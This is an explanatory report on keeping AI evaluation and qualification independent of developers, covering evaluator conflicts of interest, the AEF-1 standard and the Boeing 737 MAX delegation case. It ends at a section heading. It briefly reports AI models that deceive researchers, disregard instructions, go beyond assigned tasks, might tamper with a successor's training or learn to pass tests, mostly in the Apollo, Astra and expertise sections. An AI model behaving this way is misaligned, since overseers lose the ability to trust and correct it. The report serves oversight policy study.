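# Keeping AI evaluation and qualification independent of the firms being evaluated

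## Who tests AI systems and who decides that they may be used

AI evaluation is the testing or examination of an AI system, or of the practices around it, to find out how the system behaves and what risks it carries. Qualification is the decision, based on this evidence, that people may rely on a named system or organisation for a stated use. The firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly do both. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that these firms largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted.

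Other industries divide this work. In the United States, private laboratories test and certify products for use in workplaces, and manufacturers have no say in which laboratories count as competent. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, decides which laboratories qualify and then audits them.

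Testing and approving AI systems commonly involves six roles. A *developer* is a firm that trains an AI model. An *operator* runs or uses an AI system, and is often also the developer. An *evaluator* does the testing or examination. A *certifier* publishes a formal statement that a system or organisation meets stated requirements, and an *accreditor* decides whether evaluators and certifiers are competent and independent enough for their work. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on an evaluation without being able to check it, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or someone the system affects.

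### One model, from training to a hiring office

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026. Suppose a software company uses this model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. Where no special law applies, the work of testing the model and the tool and deciding whether they may be used is divided roughly as follows.

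| Stage | Who tests | Who judges the result | Who gives permission | Who takes the answer on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, and use inside the firm | The developer's staff; at a few firms, invited outsiders | The developer | The developer | Everyone outside the firm |
| Public release | The developer's staff and invited outsiders | The developer | The developer | Operators, insurers, regulators, the public |
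| Building the hiring tool | The software company | The software company | The software company, within the developer's terms of use | The employer |
| Use in the hiring office | The employer, if anyone | The employer | The employer | The applicants |

The developer's staff can test a model during training, using saved snapshots called checkpoints. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, says in its statement *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently external evaluations often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo worries that some of the most serious risks arise in that period. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor.

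Anthropic published its own conclusions on several kinds of risk from Fable 5.1. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and cited tests by METR, an outside research organisation, as consistent with that rating. On alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from very low to low because recent incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic itself then weighed the evidence, including METR's, and decided to release the model.

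A developer can use the same authority to hold a model back. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A developer can also decide whether government testers get access to a model before release. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that examines advanced models, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

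The software company and the employer get the system later and know less about it than the developer does. According to Kalkar and colleagues, firms that adopt AI rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test a system in their own setting. The employer in the example can run sample applications through the tool and compare the rankings, but it cannot inspect the training data or find out which results the developer left unpublished.

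A developer's general finding about a model also doesn't establish whether the model is suitable for an employer's particular use. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that only the screening may call for independent verification. Testing the screening tool alone has limits too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Job applicants cannot check any of this themselves.

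### First, second and third parties

People who work on product safety classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The product's provider carries out a first-party assessment. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. So Anthropic's tests of its own model are first-party, the employer's trial of the hiring tool is second-party, and a laboratory with no stake in either firm would be a third party. Importantly for AI, a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party.

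Government has no settled place in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators that enforce consumer protection law among its second-party examples, on the ground that they represent users. NIST, the US standards agency, puts government in a separate category.

Writers on AI auditing disagree about how to classify an outside auditor whom the developer hires and pays, which is the most common case. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this person an external auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the examined organisation has not hired. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the same person a second-party auditor. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract as internal, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) would accept the hired auditor as a third party if the auditor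 is at least ostensibly independent, but it also classes oversight by anyone with a contractual tie as internal. A promised "third-party audit" could therefore be done by a firm that the developer chose and pays, or by a journalist who has no contract with the developer.

From here on, this report uses ISO/IEC terms. A third party becomes a first party if the developer controls it, but not merely because it has a contract with the developer. The report calls an arrangement *auditee-pays* when the examined firm chooses and pays its examiner. Whether this amounts to control has to be argued, not settled by definition. The report refers to government bodies by their own names.

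### From a test result to a permission

An evaluation produces information. For the hiring tool, an evaluator might measure how often an applicant's rank changes when only the name on the application changes. Carnahan and Phelps say that a test does not include a statement that the product meets its requirements; someone has to make that statement as a further step. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations behind them, and "verification" more narrowly, for confirming whether a specific claim is true.

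An *audit* is a systematic check of a firm's claims and practices against stated criteria. Here, as in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for frontier developers, it also requires non-public information. An auditor of the hiring tool would check whether the software company ran the tests it advertises and whether its records support the results. Someone who only queried the finished product could evaluate it but not audit the company in this sense.

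*Certification* is a formal public statement that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC reserves the word for statements by third parties. A supplier's statement about its own product is called a "declaration", and Anthropic's published judgement on Fable 5.1 is closer to that. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where a failure would have minor consequences, where sellers of faulty products face penalties, or where faulty products can be taken off the market. The first condition is hard to reconcile with a document that discusses catastrophic harm, even at low probability.

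A certificate also covers only what its requirements cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard deals only with the electrical safety of the cord, the buyer learns nothing about the heating element from a pass. Similarly, a buyer would not learn whether a hiring tool ranks people fairly from a certificate that covered only its data security.

*Accreditation* applies to the evaluator or certifier instead of the product. The federal agency that recognises workplace-safety laboratories performs this function. In private systems, the chain of oversight ends with the accreditation bodies, which attest to their own compliance with the relevant standard, although similar bodies may also assess one another.

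Finally, *qualification* means deciding that a system may be used. The employer qualifies the hiring tool when it decides, on the evidence it has, to let the tool shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs. A certificate may inform that decision but does not settle it. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to a defined version, purpose, group of users and set of conditions. In their view, the employer would have to reconsider its decision if the model were updated or if the employer wanted to use the tool to hire nurses.

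### What the examined firm knows, gains and controls

The central difficulty is that the developer holds the information, gains from a good result and usually sets the terms of the examination.

People choosing an AI system depend on information about it, which typically comes from the developer's own assessments and those of outsiders. Brundage and colleagues observe that the developer knows the system from the inside but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. Publishing everything would give outsiders more information, but some details could help criminals defeat a model's safeguards or steal the model.

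A developer has a commercial interest in approving its own system, because it competes on capability and speed while also deciding whether the system is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Developers are sometimes strict with themselves, as the decision on Mythos Preview shows, but when a developer releases a system, people who rely on its judgment have little way to tell whether it was strict that time.

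Developers usually grant evaluators deep access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that some developers restricted what evaluators could learn about a model and left them very little time. Financial auditors likewise depend on clients who know more than they do and pay them. But American auditors of public companies follow common standards under a board that inspects and disciplines them, and AI evaluators have no equivalent.

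There is decent evidence that outside testing is worthwhile even on these terms. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government bodies that found safety problems, which the developers then dealt with before release. Independence would not make up for a poor test, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessment will reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

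### The position in December 2026

Outside evaluation of frontier models in the United States currently depends mostly on promises. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a firm with nearly the same access as its staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that involved six people for four months.

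The White House has added a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the firms pledged to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them and form a board committee to review the findings. Six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A few states have passed laws. Of the four that Kalkar and colleagues list, only the Illinois law requires large developers to undergo regular independent audits, starting in 2028.

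No established body supervises AI evaluators, and there is no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. The US Commerce Department has a centre for AI standards that is formally an independent division. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about its independence too.

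## What it means for an evaluator to be independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets two tests of independence: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, and they should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators could pass both tests and still use methods the developer chose, or examine the work of close friends. Independence is easier to check when it is split into six questions, because each requires different evidence.

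- Does the developer own any of the evaluator, or have a say in who runs it? Share registers and lists of board members usually answer this.
- Do the two do other business together? Free services count, as do sales in either direction.
- Do the people have personal ties? These include marriages, friendships, past jobs and job offers.
- Who decides what to test and how?
- Who has the last word on the published conclusions?
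- What can the developer do to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes? It might sue, stop paying or refuse access next time.

One arrangement can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will examine under their November agreement, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR set its own priorities within that run. A developer may also hold a power that it doesn't use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

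### Five threats from the accountants' code

Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants groups the dangers into five "threats" in its code of ethics.

A *self-interest* threat arises when examiners stand to gain or lose from the result, for example because they own shares in the developer or hope to work there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic when METR assessed the company. A *self-review* threat arises when examiners have to judge their own earlier work, such as safeguards they helped design.

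An *advocacy* threat arises when examiners promote a client's position so strongly that they lose objectivity. A consultancy that recommends a model to its customers, for example, would find it awkward to announce that the model was unsafe. A *familiarity* threat arises when a long or close relationship makes examiners too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Embedding probably adds to this threat, because evaluators spend months among the people they are assessing. METR's six embedded staff use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An *intimidation* threat arises when real or perceived pressure deters examiners from acting objectively.

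The code bans some ties outright, such as an auditor's direct financial interest in an audit client. In other cases, accountants who find a threat must remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. If an AI evaluator is friends with one engineer, it might be enough for someone else to examine that engineer's team.

The code also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Examiners have independence of mind if nothing improper affects their judgement. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would not conclude that something had compromised the examiners' judgement. Relying parties can't inspect an examiner's state of mind, so they have to judge independence by appearance.

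METR applies a similar test to itself. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy, which has staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading them. Unlike American auditors of public companies, METR has no inspector who could later disagree with its answer.

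### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has tried to turn independence into terms that developers could accept. More than 100 people signed its open letter of 18 September 2026, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

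1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
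3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board, and developers should redact only for limited reasons and a limited time.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. This calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would survive a bad report.
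5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter does not bar a developer from paying its evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. It does not mention friendship, marriage or past employment, which fall under the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

The Forum's standard, AEF-1, is more specific and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. One of its conditions is that the developer exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Readers can check these answers, unlike a general promise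 of independence. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters, and METR also contributed to the standard it now has to meet.

Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks the checklist misses too much. Its employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

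These gaps have already mattered, though they have not always hidden a tie. METR itself disclosed the job talks with Anthropic, even though the checklist's question did not cover them. But Bak-Coleman found that METR's checklist for a report evaluating OpenAI left out a contributor's recent job at OpenAI. Questions about recent employment and pending offers would fix this and take little effort to add.

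### Five evaluators and their ties

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does receive large numbers of free tokens, the units developers use to charge for using their models. Its personal ties to the companies are more extensive. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

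Accenture, a consulting company, has fewer known personal ties to Anthropic but does much more business with it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. According to the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026), in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, Accenture is also a customer for Anthropic's coding tool and helps other businesses deploy its models. If so, the arrangement fails the Forum's condition on other significant business. A finding that Claude was unsafe could also embarrass Accenture in front of clients it had supplied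 with Claude.

Goodfire, one of the four groups that OpenAI has embedded, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that has received one such offer might expect another.

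Part of Apollo Research's assignment is to assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert human control. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. This creates a mild self-review threat. Apollo also has to assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, and it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. A company that sells monitoring has some interest in finding that existing monitoring is weak, so this may bias Apollo against OpenAI. Apollo is not unusual in offering a related product. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appears on a website that also promotes a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents.

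The UK AI Security Institute answers to a government instead of to shareholders or donors, but it has depended on developers' goodwill for early access to models, and Anthropic recently withheld that access. A government that hopes for investment from AI companies may also be reluctant to offend them. The institute helps fund METR, so the two are not wholly separate checks on a developer.

The ratings below consider these ties alone. They leave out the quality of the work and the terms on which each evaluator may publish.

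| Evaluator | Developer | In its favour | Ties that count against it | Main threats | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI | Takes no money from AI companies | Free tokens, friendships, shared offices, job moves | Familiarity, self-interest | Moderate |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Has many other clients | Anthropic's payments; reported use and deployment of its products | Self-interest, self-review, advocacy | High |
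| Goodfire | OpenAI | Reportedly refused to sell itself to OpenAI | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers; investment from a rival | Self-interest, self-review | High |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | No reported investment from OpenAI | Earlier joint research; a monitoring product | Self-review, self-interest | Moderate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several | No developer owns it | Need for voluntary access; the government's economic aims | Intimidation | Low to moderate |

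### The case against METR

METR has the cleanest finances of the four private evaluators, but Gyges still thinks it cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges's essay appeared in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such a rule. Gyges also regards the free tokens as a form of payment. They are the main product developers sell, and METR's supply could be worth millions of dollars.

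The argument about donors links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has since largely cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

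Two further objections would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. METR is much smaller, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, a power that banks do not have over their supervisors.

The best evidence that METR isn't simply trying to please Anthropic is its published record. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It also found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models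 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The funding argument is also weaker than the one about friendships. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, and METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. METR is unlikely to depend on one indirect grant of $10 million to survive.

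This record shows that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning in public. It can't show which questions reviewers with friends at Anthropic might have left unasked, and METR's review of the August report agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, that the risk was low. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that METR lacks authority. METR still cannot order Anthropic to do anything, although in October it gained the right to publish without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, but its reports can still be useful to people who know about its ties to Anthropic.

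### Hard cases

An evaluator that accepts no money from a developer may still need the developer to grant it access again next year. Its staff know that a harsh report could be their last, and they may soften it even if nobody at the developer asks them to. A finance-based definition of independence would miss this pressure, which depends on whether the developer can end the relationship without giving a reason. METR published its critical review in May, and Anthropic widened METR's access in October, which is somewhat reassuring. However, that is one developer in a year of intense public attention, and a developer under less scrutiny might behave differently.

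A developer's former employees may sympathise with old colleagues, still own shares or have to judge their own work. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The later report concerned mental health, so the overlap may have been small, but readers could judge this only if they knew about the earlier work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period is most useful for evaluators who want to join the developer, because it makes a favourable report less likely to help them get a job there. When it applies to people who have just left a developer, it also excludes those who know its systems best.

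A rival of the firm being evaluated may also fund the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. He points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not expressly prevent even a controlling rival from financing an evaluator. Such an evaluator could be entirely independent of OpenAI and still profit from OpenAI's embarrassment. Elon Musk has proposed a more extreme version, in which American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but they would also have strong reasons to find fault and to look for trade secrets.

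### Independence and impartiality

An evaluator whose staff want AI development to stop could still pass all six tests of independence from the firm. It would pass if no developer owned it, paid it or employed its staff's friends, and if it chose its own methods and had enough money to survive any retaliation. A developer could still reasonably object that the evaluator had reached its conclusions before it saw the evidence.

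The ISO/IEC vocabulary for product assessment distinguishes *independence*, which is freedom from another party's control or authority, from *impartiality*, which is objectivity about the outcome. The imagined evaluator is independent but perhaps not impartial. Its staff might report a reassuring result faithfully despite their strong opinions, but a list of shareholders and contracts would not show whether they had. Those relying on its evaluations would need to see whether it had fixed its methods in advance, whether others could repeat its tests, and whether it had ever published results unwelcome to its own side.

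The dispute over effective altruism mixes up these two questions. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its supporters give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties both to the movement and to the companies they would examine. One example was a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

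Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators are not independent of AI companies, because billionaires who invest in the companies also fund charities that set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. The head of Guidelight, which belongs to the Forum, previously worked at OpenAI and at a funder linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector funded by a charity with similar links to BP and Shell. He says his argument is about this structure and public trust in it, regardless of what the individuals intend.

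Evaluators who expect a catastrophe could also be accused of the opposite bias, reading ambiguous evidence as alarming. Tracing grants won't settle whether they are impartial. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, which is evidence against alarmism but not against the suspicion that METR is too gentle with the company. Choosing evaluators from outside the movement would not remove the difficulty either, because they may have business ties to Anthropic, as Accenture does.

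### The price of expertise

AI companies and safety officials defend close ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because an evaluator with no ties and little knowledge of how models are trained might accept a weak test without realising it is weak. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations omit important matters, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

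The state of the science makes this trade-off worse. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" overstates what anyone can currently do. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the tests. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement. Friendship or ambition can affect a judgement undetected, because a second laboratory can't repeat it the way it could repeat a measurement.

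Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. Experts with a relevant tie, including one to a competing manufacturer, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. AI evaluators could similarly let a developer's former employees explain its systems and suggest where to look, but have colleagues without such ties choose the final tests and sign the conclusions. It may be hard to find enough of those colleagues in a small field.

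Using several evaluators is another way to get expertise without relying on people who all have the same ties. METR's friendships and Accenture's contracts could bias them in different ways, so a conclusion that both reached separately would deserve more trust than either one's alone. The benefit is smaller if both need the same developer to give them access again next year.

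## Which functions should be separated, and from whom

An evaluator can be free of every tie to a developer and still change very little if the developer chooses which risks to look for, sets the passing mark and decides whether to release the model. The argument for taking some of these functions away from the firm has four premises:

1. People who rely on an AI system cannot check it themselves.
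2. The firm gains from a favourable finding.
3. That gain bends findings, even when nobody intends to mislead.
4. Giving a function to someone else reduces the bending at a bearable cost.

### What buyers can check and what firms gain

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a market for lemons, where buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one discount every seller's claims, so a careful firm can't charge more for its care. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has an interest in the result because the paper argues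 for independent certification. Still, if professional investors struggle to judge an AI company, job applicants are unlikely to do better.

Public authorities also struggle to get data about algorithmic systems. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about its own system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly or on time.

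The need for separation depends on the claim, because some claims are much easier to check than others. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. A customer who uses one has little need to trust the firm whose model wrote the proof. No comparable program can establish that a hiring tool is fair or that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

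Firms gain from good findings, since a model that passes can go on sale. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that companies can quietly weaken the internal teams that might object, and mention that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. But firms also lose money and customers when a product fails in public, which gives them a reason to be strict. This reason is weaker when other people bear the harm. A developer would lose customers if its chatbot kept crashing, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic that its model had helped to cause.

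### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft in 2017 but left much of the certification work to Boeing.

Under the FAA's delegation programme, some of a manufacturer's employees act as the FAA's representatives and check whether designs meet its rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

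The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. But Boeing had a lot of influence over which designs the FAA saw as new. In 2013 its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed not to emphasise that MCAS was new, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

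In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share it. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but the FAA didn't hear about those concerns either.

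The test itself worked, but people inside the company distorted the result afterwards, when they decided what it meant and who needed to know. Having an independent laboratory repeat the simulator session might have added little, but requiring the company to send the result to the regulator could have helped a great deal.

There is also direct evidence of pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

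Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they investigated only Boeing's part of the delegation programme. The case also became famous because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often delegation distorts findings. It does show how this can happen without anyone falsifying a test, and in some instances without anyone breaking a rule.

Moving a decision out of the firm achieves little if the new decision-maker gives way to the firm. According to the committee, FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety.

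### The defence of delegation

After the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended delegation, saying it had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades" (Intelligent Aerospace, *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets*, 2019). Doing all the delegated work in-house would have taken about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. According to FAA testimony published by the US Department of Transportation, the United States has delegated such work in some form since the 1920s, and the FAA still sets the safety standards and makes the key decisions.

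Manufacturers' engineers also know their aircraft better than government inspectors do, which is why aviation authorities around the world delegate to them. The safety record was excellent, with one passenger fatality on US airlines between 2010 and 2018, when they operated more than ten million flights a year.

This is a strong defence of delegating routine checks, but a much weaker one of letting Boeing influence which features the FAA would treat as routine. The cost estimate also assumes that the FAA would take back all the delegated work, when it could have taken back only the riskiest. At the hearing where Elwell gave his estimate, the Transportation Department's inspector general said his office had found weaknesses in how the FAA supervised the programme (Aviation Today, 2019).

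The FAA later narrowed delegation but did not abolish it. In a hearing transcript from the Office of Senator Cantwell (2021), the agency's next head agreed that it had limited delegation, particularly to Boeing. Later testimony from the US Department of Transportation describes a cap on MAX production, more inspectors at Boeing's factories and an independent study of possible reforms to delegation.

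AI regulators have fewer experts than the FAA had, and they lack the settled standards and long safety record it could draw on. This makes it harder for them to take over a developer's work, but also harder to supervise the work they leave with the developer.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Firms sometimes decide against releasing their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected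 it to be a major improvement on its predecessor.

The decision is evidence that commercial interest doesn't always win. But customers don't want a model that disregards instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly coincided with the public's. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents caused several public incidents that year.

Boeing also made good decisions, such as stopping all MAX test flights in May 2017 because a supplier might have delivered defective engine parts. Anyone who judged Boeing by that decision would have thought well of its safety culture, without knowing about the simulator result or the internal warnings. An investigation that obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records later revealed them. Outsiders know equally little about any concerns raised before OpenAI's other launches.

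I think the evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise. What a firm stands to gain sometimes biases its findings, probably more often when outsiders would bear the harm and wouldn't see the evidence. This is enough to justify some separation, because people who rely on the findings can't tell which ones are biased.

### Ten functions

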